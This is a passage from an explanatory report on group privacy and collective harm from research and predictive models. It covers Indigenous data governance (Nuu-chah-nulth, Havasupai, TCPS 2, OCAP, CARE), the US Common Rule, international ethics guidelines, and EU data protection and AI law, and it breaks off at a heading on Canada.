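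The harms that the regulators list in the announcement include inaccurate inferences about people but not accurate ones, such as a correct estimate that a woman is ill when she has told nobody. The guidance they request is also limited to AI research "involving human participants". Unless the agencies change Article 2.4 as well, researchers could still train a model on anonymous survey answers without any board considering the people it might later be used on.

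## Community authority over data in research with Indigenous peoples

Canada's research ethics policy, TCPS 2, is stricter about anonymous data when they concern an Indigenous community. Its Chapter 9, *Research Involving the First Nations, Inuit, and Métis Peoples of Canada* (2022), can require a research ethics board to review a study because the results would identify a community, even if they don't identify any individual.

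Group privacy has developed furthest in research with Indigenous peoples, partly because many Indigenous communities have governing bodies that can exercise it, and partly because of a long history of harmful research. Researchers have taken sacred songs and stories, kept data and benefits to themselves, and published findings that stigmatised entire communities. Two disputes over blood samples are among the most prominent examples.

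### The Nuu-chah-nulth blood samples

The Nuu-chah-nulth are a group of First Nations on the west coast of Vancouver Island. Many of them have arthritis and related diseases, and in the early 1980s Richard Ward, a geneticist at the University of British Columbia, offered to look for a hereditary cause. With $330,000 from the federal health department, his team surveyed 1,878 of about 2,300 adults and took blood from 883 people, including some children. The consent form covered only rheumatic disease and its possible hereditary causes, according to *Genetic researcher uses Nuu-chah-nulth blood for unapproved studies in Genetic Anthropology*, an article in the Nuu-chah-nulth newspaper Ha-Shilth-Sa.

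Ward found no genetic cause. He published this result but did not report it to the donors, and he took the blood with him when he moved to Utah and later to Oxford. Wiwchar (2004), a reporter for the same newspaper, describes how Ward used the blood to study ancestry and lent it to other researchers, who studied topics ranging from HIV to population genetics. In 1991 Ward concluded that the Nuu-chah-nulth had been a distinct genetic group for 41,000 to 78,000 years, although many anthropologists believed that people had reached the Americas only 15,000 to 33,000 years ago.

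More than 1,400 of the adults had given no blood, but the conclusion applied to their ancestors as well as the donors'. It was not insulting, and the donors who spoke to the newspaper objected mainly to the use of their blood for a purpose they had not agreed to.

The newspaper broke the story in September 2000. Wiwchar's *Ward Responds* quotes Ward's apology and his offer to return or destroy the samples. Ward died in February 2003. That July the Nuu-chah-nulth Tribal Council voted to set up its own committee to review research proposals, and in January 2004 the blood was returned to the University of British Columbia. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Blood taken for research destroyed* reports that Larry Baird, a donor who had campaigned for its return, took what was left to a hospital for disposal on 17 July, apparently in 2013. But destroying the blood could not recall the genetic data from the samples,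 which researchers had long been obtaining through GenBank, a public database.

### The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona State University

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe for decades, to look into its high rate of diabetes. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), a decision of the Arizona Court of Appeals, describes in detail what followed. Because no trial had taken place, the judges had to read the evidence in the tribe's favour.

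Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people, and they soon concluded that genes did not explain the diabetes. Markow had meanwhile obtained a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe. Researchers at her university and elsewhere later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the canyon.

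The donors believed they had agreed to diabetes research, but the form they signed allowed research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native) reports this wording and puts the number of donors at about 400. The wording might cover schizophrenia, but hardly migration. Markow denied any wrongdoing. Even if every donor had knowingly agreed to the migration research, its conclusion would still have been about the origins of the whole tribe.

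In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's defence of a dissertation based on the samples. She asked how he had obtained the donors' permission but did not get a clear answer. The tribe then banished the university's employees from its reservation. In a formal notice of claim, the tribe accused the university of invading its members' "personal privacy" and the tribe's own "cultural and religious privacy". It later offered to settle for $50 million.

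No court decided whether a tribe can have privacy of this kind. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe brought on its members' behalf, though it let the tribe sue in its own name for wrongs such as fraud and trespass. The 2008 appeal concerned only whether the notices contained enough detail. The judges revived the case, and the parties settled in April 2010. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced an apology to the Havasupai people, the return of the samples to the tribe, scholarships, and plans to seek funding for a clinic and a high school. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, report that 41 individual members shared $700,000, or about $17,000 each.

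### When researchers must involve a community

Chapter 9 recognises three kinds of community that can act or speak as a collective. A territorial community, such as a First Nation with reserve lands, has a governing body. An organisational community, such as a friendship centre that serves Indigenous people in a city, has a mandate and formal leaders. A community of interest, such as people working to preserve a language, may have a changing membership and no official leader.

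Under Article 9.1, researchers must seek engagement with an Indigenous community if their work is likely to affect its welfare and they expect to recruit its members. The article lists five situations that require this: research on Indigenous lands, recruitment based on Indigenous identity, questions about cultural heritage or a community's unique characteristics, the use of Indigenous identity as a variable, and results that refer to Indigenous peoples. A university that trained a model to predict diabetes would therefore have to seek engagement if Indigenous identity were one of the inputs. If it used postcodes instead, they might serve as a close substitute for Indigenous identity, and the board would have to notice for itself that the study could affect a community.

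Researchers and the community decide together what form the engagement takes. A study of diabetes in Pond Inlet, an Inuit hamlet in Nunavut, would normally need the hamlet council's agreement. Another community might want to run the study jointly with the researchers, or simply not object to it.

Article 9.16 requires researchers and their community partners to address privacy "for communities and individuals" early on. This goes further than Chapter 5, where the Panel on Research Ethics defines privacy as an individual's right. One practical reason for the requirement is that replacing names with codes may not hide who said what in a small community where most people know one another, and outsiders may recognise the village even if the researchers disguise it. A member's privacy can also be at risk within the community. Some people are reluctant to answer questions from an interviewer who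 is also a neighbour, and researchers must not give community partners anyone's personal information without that person's consent.

A community that collaborates on a study should also have a chance to help interpret the findings and review them before publication. Under Article 9.17, if the two sides cannot agree, the researchers should either let the community make its own view known or report the disagreement accurately. The community cannot use this article to block publication. For example, a tribe that agreed to a study of its ancestry and disliked the result could publish its own account of its origins beside the geneticists', but could not suppress theirs. A community has most control over publication before anyone has given data, because a research agreement signed then can keep sacred knowledge secret or limit the release of results.

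### Reusing data and linking anonymous files

Chapter 9 cites the Nuu-chah-nulth protests to explain why reusing data and samples remains sensitive. Under Article 9.20, a board must review any reuse of material that is identifiable as coming from an Indigenous community. Unless the data are publicly available or legally accessible, researchers must also engage the community if there is no research agreement, or if neither the agreement nor the donors' original consent covers the new use. This rule would have required Ward to go back to the Nuu-chah-nulth before studying their ancestry. Deleting the donors' names would not have exempted him, because the samples would still have been labelled as Nuu-chah-nulth. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that such labels can lead to stigma even when nobody can identify the donors.

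Article 9.21 exempts research from the duty to engage if it relies only on public information protected by law, or on information in the public domain in which nobody expects privacy. Researchers should still seek culturally informed advice. If the Nuu-chah-nulth data in GenBank count as public in this sense, anyone could study the people's ancestry again without asking them.

Article 9.22 deals with anonymous files that identify a community only when someone combines them. Suppose one survey lists 200 settlements by code number, with the approximate population of each and its rate of a stigmatised illness. Another survey uses the same codes and records which settlements have no road access. Forty settlements have about 600 residents and six have no road access, but only one fits both descriptions, and it is a First Nation. Anyone who links the files can learn that 30 per cent of its residents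 have the illness, though not which ones.

As the general exemption for anonymous data is usually read, no board would have to review this work, because it identifies no individual. But Article 9.22 requires review if there is a reasonable prospect that linking the files could generate information identifiable as coming from a specific Indigenous community or a segment of the Indigenous population. The board may then require the researchers to engage the community. This protects all 600 residents, including those who answered neither survey.

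### Whether the rule could protect algorithmic groups

Boards may draw on Chapter 9 for research with other distinct communities, so they could apply it to a religious settlement, for example. But shoppers above a purchase threshold are not even a community of interest, because they have not come together for any purpose.

Article 9.22, however, requires only a review and lets the board decide whether engagement is also necessary. A board can review a study without finding anyone who speaks for the group, so the review requirement could in principle protect an algorithmic group.

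It is hard to decide when an algorithmic group is identifiable. A First Nation exists before anyone links the files, and outsiders know it by name, whereas almost any predictive model can define a new algorithmic group. If ethics boards had to review every study that could identify such a group, they would have to review nearly all predictive research. A narrower rule might require review when researchers intend to produce a model that estimates a sensitive fact about people who gave them no data. This rule could apply to a model trained on anonymous survey answers, which Article 9.22 covers only if the work could identify an Indigenous community.

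### OCAP, CARE and the data steward

Many First Nations also have their own rules, based on the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP), which the First Nations Information Governance Centre explains in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*. A community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. It may seek control over every stage of research that affects it. It must have access to data about itself wherever they are held, and may decide who else has access. Possession means physical control of the data, which makes the other claims enforceable. The Nuu-chah-nulth could claim ownership of their blood samples, but did not possess them during the years they were stored in Oxford.

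The steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey established the principles in 1998. The Centre mentions both blood disputes as part of the motivation, but neither became public until later. The timing is better explained by older complaints, such as that researchers chose their subjects without consulting communities and never returned the results. Each First Nation may interpret the principles in its own way.

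A data steward is an organisation that looks after data on a community's behalf. In the regional health survey, communities chose a regional organisation to hold the data, while local authorities decided who could use it. The steward assessed each request and made a recommendation to the authorities, which in practice strongly influenced their decisions.

Franks (2025), in *Principles, frameworks, and prompts for action*, quotes clauses from a contract in which the Centre is the steward. A First Nations organisation keeps the original records and full ownership of them. The Centre receives an anonymised copy, which it may use only for the agreed purposes and period, and the federal agency involved has no rights to the data. Anonymisation under this contract protects individuals without ending the organisation's control, whereas under the general rules of TCPS 2 people usually lose their say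 over data once the data are anonymised. The Assembly of First Nations' *First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025) repeats a call for regional centres that would provide data services and answer to the First Nations they serve.

OCAP is specific to First Nations, while the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed CARE in 2019, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) describes CARE as a complement to OCAP that puts more emphasis on relationships and collective well-being. A steward could use OCAP to establish who must approve a request, and CARE to ask whether the community would benefit from it. CARE does not mention ownership, but Franks quotes a description of a Sámi framework that adds it.

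### Training data for artificial intelligence

A steward can refuse a request for data, but AI developers often collect material from the internet without asking. *IKTRACE* reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which works on a family of Indigenous languages, prohibits unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly taken from it. Deleting the files would not by itself change a model already trained on them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a training dataset can be fully open and still violate a community's collective authority.

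A community's refusal to share data can achieve more than one person's, depending on what the model is for. Developers who want a program to write in a language with few speakers may have almost nothing to train it on except that community's data. A company that wants to predict diabetes can train its model on other people's data and apply it to members of a First Nation. Franks counts all data about First Nations as First Nations data, which would seem to include such predictions, but the company would have to respect the principles only if a law or contract required it.

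The Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a resolution chiefs adopted on 3 December 2025, calls for such a law. The chiefs want strict regulations in line with OCAP that would make AI systems transparent and guarantee payment for the use of First Nations data. They also ask that, when the federal government uses AI to deliver services, it obtain the free, prior and informed consent of any First Nation affected. That demand covers the use of a model as well as its training, so it would apply even if the model had not been trained on First Nations data. The resolution has no legal force of its own. It directs the Assembly's committees to develop a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026.

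### Members who disagree and people outside any community

Researchers need each participant's consent even when the community has approved the study. Any member can refuse to give blood for a genetic study, for example, after the council has approved it. If the council turns the study down, the researchers normally cannot recruit on its land. This arrangement is close to the idea that a group's right should bind only outsiders, but members who would have liked to volunteer lose the opportunity.

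Because leaders might turn researchers away to avoid scrutiny, Article 9.7 allows research that critically examines Indigenous governments and others in authority without engaging leaders in the usual way. The chapter's example is Sisters in Spirit, a project that the Native Women's Association of Canada launched in 2005. Its researchers interviewed the families of missing and murdered women and examined whether Indigenous and non-Indigenous public institutions had done enough to protect the women. In other studies, researchers should seek out people who may have no voice in the leadership, such as women who have suffered abuse or people living with HIV.

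Elected leaders may not be the only authority in a community. In an Inuit community, the hamlet council, a circle of Elders and a hunters' organisation may all have a claim to oversee the same research. Researchers should seek approval from both formal and customary leaders and tell the research ethics board if the two disagree, but TCPS 2 has no rule for deciding who prevails.

Most people in Canada who identify as Indigenous live outside separate First Nations, Inuit or Métis communities. Friendship centres and similar organisations can help protect these people in research, but those they serve may not regard the organisations as their representatives. Researchers must therefore tell prospective participants about any collaboration with such an organisation, including how they will share data with it. A board can waive community engagement and rely on individual consent if it is satisfied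 that the participants are not identified with any community, or that the study will not affect one.

A woman of Haida descent who belongs to no Indigenous community could take part in a national survey about a federal policy without anyone else's approval. If she offered her DNA to a study of Haida ancestry, the researchers would probably have to engage the Haida first. If she refused but the community agreed, the researchers could still publish conclusions about her ancestors, and she would have had no say in the community's decision.

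## How other research ethics policies handle harm to groups

A Canadian research ethics board can ask for changes to a study because its findings might harm a community, including members who did not take part. US federal regulations discourage the equivalent committee, an institutional review board (IRB), from considering some of this harm.

These regulations are known as the Common Rule because many federal departments share them. They apply to research on human subjects that those departments conduct, fund or otherwise regulate, and many universities apply them more widely. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the wording that has applied to newly approved studies since January 2019.

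Before approving a study, an IRB must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge. But under section 46.111(a)(2), the IRB "should not consider" the long-range effects that might follow if people put a study's findings to use. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

An IRB may therefore consider the value of the knowledge a study might produce, but not the harm people may later do with it. In the hypothetical loyalty-card study, the IRB could consider that thousands of people outside the study might be diagnosed earlier, but it should not consider the 441 healthy customers who might lose their insurance.

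It is less clear whether the limit covers stigma, because a report of a high disease rate can damage a neighbourhood's reputation on the day it appears, and that is not a long-range effect. There is also disagreement about how binding "should not" is. Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, describe colleagues who regard the limit as absolute and others who think an IRB may choose not to follow it.

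### Why the United States limits what boards consider

The limit comes from a national commission that Congress created in 1974. Its recommendations on IRBs appear in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). The commission's example was the effect of research on policy "affecting a segment of the population", so it had groups in mind. It added that an institution might consider such effects when deciding whether to allow a study, and that the IRB could advise the institution. The Common Rule doesn't give IRBs this advisory role. A university can still refuse to host a study its IRB has approved, but nobody has to ask it to consider harm to groups.

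The same commission wrote the Belmont Report, the main statement of American research ethics. According to *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research*, the Belmont Report recognises that research can harm a whole group, including members who did not take part. The commission evidently knew about this risk but did not want IRBs to decide what to do about it.

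Doerr and Meeder suggest that researchers feared IRBs would block vital studies out of concern for the public good. They quote a commissioner, Albert Jonsen, who warned of a "slippery slope" if the commission gave more weight to justice. However, Jonsen's stated worry was a different one, that the good of the community would again become the justification for research. A board that weighs the community's good might accept more harm to participants to achieve it.

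The fear of censorship has some basis. A board that could weigh effects on policy might stop a study because its members disliked the conclusions it could support. *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), a report by the American Association of University Professors, raises a related concern when it describes parts of the federal IRB regulations as a threat to academic freedom, though it is about the review of low-risk methods in general.

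Some valuable research is meant to damage a group's reputation. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, recall a field study of racial discrimination in housing in which researchers wanted to interview landlords. Critics of the early regulations argued that requiring everyone's consent could rule out such research. A duty to prevent harm to landlords as a group could also rule it out.

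An IRB can consider a harm without giving the people affected a veto. Doerr and Meeder think that harm to a group should rarely stop a study, and they warn against paternalism. They argue for change because the findings of big-data research often become algorithms that hospitals apply to everyone. They cite a widely used program that estimated how ill patients were from what their care had cost. Because Black patients had less access to care, the program underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

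### People and data outside the Common Rule

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Private information is identifiable if the researcher can readily find out whose it is.

The 1,000 loyalty-card volunteers would be human subjects because the researchers recruited them. If the researchers then removed names and other identifying details from the volunteers' records and gave the records to another university, a team there could train a model on them without the work counting as human subjects research. In Canada, this reuse of anonymised records would generally need an ethics board's approval.

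If the second team ran its model on named customers, those customers would probably become human subjects, because the team would be generating identifiable private information about them. Even then, the study might be exempt if the identifiable information it reused was publicly available, or if the researchers recorded information in a form that did not readily identify anyone and neither contacted nor re-identified the people.

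Metcalf and Crawford object that the rule judges risk by what kind of data researchers use and how they obtain them, not by what they do with the data afterwards. They describe a Brazilian study that matched a financial institution's records with Twitter profiles. The researchers found that people with similar access to credit tended to be connected, and suggested that lenders could use such connections to judge creditworthiness. In another case, New York City released data on 173 million taxi rides, and a researcher showed how someone could guess which drivers were devout Muslims from whether they stopped at prayer times.

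When Metcalf and Crawford wrote, the government was proposing to exclude most research on public data from the rule. The final version exempts such research instead, so most of it still avoids a full review. The government had also proposed to treat biological samples without names as human subjects, an idea that *Our Theater of Anonymity* links to publicity about the misuse of samples. The final rule covers only identifiable samples. That proposal would have given donors more control over their blood, but members of their community who had not donated would still have had no say.

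Some people face risks from research without being its subjects. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the federal Office for Human Research Protections' summary of a workshop it held, acknowledges that no regulation requires their protection. The workshop's examples included the sexual partners of volunteers whom researchers had deliberately infected with gonorrhoea. The organisers excluded risks that arise from the knowledge a study produces, which are the main risks in predictive modelling. One speaker nevertheless included a case based on the Havasupai dispute, in which later studies of donated samples could stigmatise the whole community.

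The Common Rule requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". These reports may alert officials to harm to people outside a study, but only after something has gone wrong.

The Common Rule also leaves in force any tribal law that gives research subjects additional protection. A tribe can therefore require researchers to obtain its approval, which a patients' association or a neighbourhood cannot do under the rule.

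### International guidelines

Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) write in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that the United States is the only country that prohibits research ethics committees from considering the downstream consequences of research. The US rule uses "should not", so "prohibits" may be too strong, but the main international guidelines do differ from it.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO founded, issued its current guidelines for health research in 2016. The guidelines warn that a study may suggest, rightly or wrongly, that a group has an unusually high rate of alcoholism, mental illness or sexually transmitted disease. This could expose all the group's members to discrimination, so ethics committees should consider the interests of everyone concerned.

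The CIOMS guidelines also protect groups when researchers want to reuse data without consent. A committee may allow this if the research has important social value, would not be feasible otherwise, and poses no more than minimal risk to participants or to the group they belong to. The corresponding condition in the Common Rule covers only risk to the subjects. If researchers wanted to test a model on identifiable hospital records without asking the patients, a committee following CIOMS would have to consider what the results might mean for other people with the same illness. It would have less reason to consider healthy people whom the model might wrongly flag elsewhere.

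Under CIOMS, a committee may exempt some research from review, such as the analysis of public data in which researchers have anonymised or coded anything that could identify persons or groups. A file of disease rates for named villages would not meet this condition even if it contained no individual records. Where custom requires a community leader's permission, researchers should respect this, but the permission cannot replace individual consent.

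The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, is more limited. It requires researchers to compare the risks to "individuals and groups involved in the research" with the benefits to them and to others affected by the condition. It therefore covers benefits to people outside the study, but does not expressly cover harm to them. A neighbourhood under study might count as a group involved in the research, but people whom a model classifies years later would hardly qualify.

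The 2024 revision added a call for researchers to engage with participants and their communities before, during and after a study, but it doesn't give a community the power to refuse. Its consent requirements for stored data cover identifiable and re-identifiable data, so they would not apply to a file that nobody could link to individuals.

For databases meant for many future uses, the Declaration of Helsinki refers to the World Medical Association's 2016 version of the Declaration of Taipei. Under the Taipei declaration, an ethics committee must approve the creation of such a database and the later uses of its data. Those in charge must consult the people whose data it holds and their communities, but the rights of individuals take precedence over other interests. The Taipei declaration names discrimination as a concern but sets no test for harm to groups, and it covers only identifiable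 data. People must be told before they consent that they may be unable to withdraw once their data are no longer identifiable, and the declaration does not give their communities control over the data at that point.

WHO's November 2024 guidance on human genome data gives communities more prominence. Its first principle affirms the right of individuals and communities to make decisions about such data. But the guidance consists of principles for governments and institutions to implement, and it does not specify who would decide for a scattered population or what should happen when relatives disagree.

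### Australia's approach to non-participants

Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research addresses people outside a study more directly. Since 2007 it has included risks to non-participants among those that researchers and committees should consider. One of its examples is research on attitudes in a small community, which might lead to discrimination or affect property values.

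This broad view of risk matters for data without names. Under the 2023 edition, since replaced by a 2025 edition, an institution may exempt research on such data from ethics review only if the research is also lower risk, a category that excludes studies with a foreseeable risk of harm. A study likely to stigmatise a town should therefore need review even if the researchers never receive a name. However, whoever decides on the exemption has to notice the risk, which is harder when the group will not exist until a model creates it.

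Researchers working with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples should show that the relevant communities support the project. Other groups have no general right to approve or refuse research.

### What boards do in practice

Committees may not consider harm to groups even when a policy lets them. *Empowering human research ethics committees to review genomics applications* reports interviews about an online course for Australian committee members. One genomics expert thought the course dealt less clearly with risks to families and communities. Another said researchers should include a plan for harm to groups in their ethics application. These comments are about the training and do not show how often committees ask for such a plan.

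In the United States, too, Doerr and Meeder found little research on how IRBs apply the limit on long-range effects, and they recommended a survey. An older study, cited in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, recorded 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of cases, but in half the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. If boards often omit this comparison for participants, removing the limit might not be enough to make them examine risks to anyone else.

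These boards may also not be the right bodies for the task. In *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2020) describe many inconsistent guidelines that give no clear answer on who should oversee big-data research or by what criteria. Waeiss and colleagues oppose giving more work to IRBs, which they consider overburdened and poorly equipped to foresee the consequences of AI. They also doubt that warning volunteers would help much, because declining to take part would not protect them.

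Waeiss and colleagues prefer to make researchers think about these risks earlier, as Stanford University does through its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants to participating grant programmes describe the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and explain how they will reduce those risks. A faculty panel may ask for improvements, and researchers receive no money until they complete the review. The review is separate from the IRB, so the Common Rule's limit does not apply to it.

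In 2021 the programme's founders, led by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, published an evaluation of its first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals for AI research. Harm to minority groups was among the problems the panel raised most often. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58 per cent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. Because so few answered, the true share who felt this could plausibly be anywhere between 37 and 77 per cent.

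These results suggest that researchers can tolerate a process in which they discuss harm to groups. The survey measured the researchers' own opinions, so it does not establish that any group was better protected. Waeiss, Levi and Magnus also helped write the evaluation, so their support for the programme is not independent evidence. They concede that such reviews take a lot of work and could become a routine checklist if a university had to conduct thousands.

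Waeiss and colleagues were responding to a proposal by Carolyn Chapman and co-authors, who had asked whether the Common Rule needed revision to deal with group harm. The proposal drew 15 commentaries. Chapman and colleagues replied in *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025) that they had mainly wanted to start a discussion about what, if anything, should change.

The policies compare as follows, with Canada's TCPS 2 included:

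| Policy | Harm to groups | People who took no part | Review of anonymous data | Community approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule (2018) | No express test; long-range effects excluded | No general protection | Not required | Only where other law, such as tribal law, requires it |
| CIOMS (2016) | Yes | Yes, as members of an affected group | Exemption possible | Leaders' permission where custom requires it |
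| Declaration of Taipei (2016) | Discrimination mentioned, but no test | Communities consulted | Outside its scope | Consultation only |
| Declaration of Helsinki (2024) | Yes, for groups involved | Mainly as beneficiaries | Outside its scope if nobody can re-identify the data | Engagement only |
| Australia's National Statement (2023) | Yes | Yes | Exemption possible if lower risk | Support expected from Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities |
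| WHO genome guidance (2024) | Yes | Yes, through families and communities | No detailed rule | Right to decide affirmed, but no procedure |
| TCPS 2 (2022) | Yes | Yes, especially members of an affected community | Usually exempt if anonymous from the start | Mainly for Indigenous communities |

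## What data protection law covers, and proposals for collective control

Data protection law binds a shop or an insurer that uses a finished model, whereas research ethics policies rarely do. In the European Union (EU), the main one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. People can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them, object to some uses and complain to a national authority, but they have these rights only over data about themselves.

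Suppose a university in an EU country ran the hypothetical loyalty-card study with 1,000 volunteers, and a shop later applied the model to its other customers. The GDPR would cover some stages and not others:

| Stage | Does the GDPR apply? | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, unless the organisation using them cannot reasonably identify anyone | Volunteers and identifiable relatives |
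| Trained model | Only if someone could extract personal data from it | People whose data trained it |
| Prediction about a customer | Yes | That customer |
| Group profile | No | Nobody, until someone applies it to a person |

### Training data and the trained model

The volunteers' diagnoses are health data, one of the GDPR's "special categories", which organisations may use only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. An aunt whose illness appears in a volunteer's questionnaire can also complain if somebody could identify her from it, but the neighbour who never heard of the study cannot, because the training data contain nothing about her.

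Coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency invited comments from its shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. In case C-413/23 P, the EU Court of Justice held in September 2025 that such comments remain personal data for the agency, but not necessarily for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them. The agency still had to tell people who might receive their comments when it collected them. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. On this reasoning, a company that received the volunteers' coded records and could not identify anyone could train a model on them outside the GDPR.

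The shop might prefer to train a model on its own sales records. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies often want to reuse data they already hold for prediction and profiling. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a new use must generally be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data. The company also needs a legal basis. Its own "legitimate interest" can be enough for training if it passes a three-step test, as IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* explains. The interest must be lawful, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Health data also require one of the special exceptions.

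The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, states in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract those data from it or obtain them through queries (EDPB, 2024). Velli (2024) notes that the organisation responsible must provide evidence of this.

The simple loyalty-card model would easily pass the anonymity test, since it consists of two numbers. But the test concerns only the people whose data trained the model, so a model that passes can still estimate the neighbour's chance of being ill. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and the Board does not think that unlawful training would make its later use unlawful. Anyone who uses the model must still follow the GDPR when entering a customer's data.

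### The prediction and the group profile

Once the shop runs the model on the neighbour's purchases, the resulting estimate is personal data because it is about an identifiable person. Several judgments suggest that it is also health data, even though she disclosed no illness.

C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the Court held that the rules on special categories of data applied to the publication. In C-21/23 (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even without a prescription and even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. It has not ruled on ordinary supermarket purchases. In C-252/21 (2023), which concerned Facebook,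 it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The 441 healthy customers whom the model flags could therefore complain, as could the 144 who are ill.

If the shop sold its estimates to an insurer, the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions might also apply. Case C-634/21 (2023) involved a woman who had been refused a loan and challenged her score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances, and the limits are stricter for health data.

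C-203/22 (2025) began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessor had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not suffice. In the loyalty-card example, the insurer would have to explain that the neighbour's purchases of indigestion tablets had raised her score, and perhaps how her score would have differed without them. It could not just send her the numbers −5.45 and 4.33. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

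The neighbour can use these rights only if she finds out about the estimate. She would also find it difficult to correct, because 24.6 per cent is the correct illness rate among volunteers with her buying pattern, whether or not she is ill.

The statement that customers with this pattern have a 24.6 per cent chance of being ill is a group profile. It does not relate to an identifiable person, so the shop can sell it without following the GDPR. Similarly, if a newspaper prints a town's high disease rate, the residents have no grounds for complaint under the GDPR unless someone uses the rate in a decision about one of them.

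A customer who is worse off because of how he compares with others has a clearer position under data protection law than under research ethics policies. The man who pays more for insurance because he buys neither running shoes nor medicine is not part of any group under study, but the insurer cannot set his premium without using his personal data. He can ask for those data, and for an explanation if the decision was automated.

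### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data. Since February 2025 it has banned certain systems that judge people by inferred traits, including systems for social scoring. The Act defines social scoring as evaluating people "or groups of persons" over time by their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The social scoring ban applies if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. It is one of the few EU rules that expressly protect groups from harmful classification.

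Other bans cover systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, and systems that predict crimes solely from a person's profile or personality. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. None of these bans clearly covers the loyalty-card model, which uses purchases instead of biometric data. A health insurer could argue that a customer's probable health is related to her premium, so the ban on social scoring would apply only if the premium was unjustified or disproportionate.

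The Act also treats health and life insurers' risk models as high-risk and requires insurers to assess which groups the use of these models is likely to affect. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, so a patients' association could do so without showing that the insurer held data about any member. In June 2026 the EU approved amendments that ban apps for creating fake nude images. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, describes the other changes as simplifications that keep the Act's main provisions.

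The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under one change, data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. More companies could then have trained models on coded records without having to follow the GDPR. The member states rejected this change in their negotiating position of 21 October 2026 but supported allowing sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards. The campaign group noyb attacked this as "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

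Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments from its members. The Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse people's requests for access to their personal data if the requests were made for purposes other than data protection. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, points out that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. Drivers who compare the data they receive may be able to work out how an algorithm has grouped them, which none could do alone.

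### Canada

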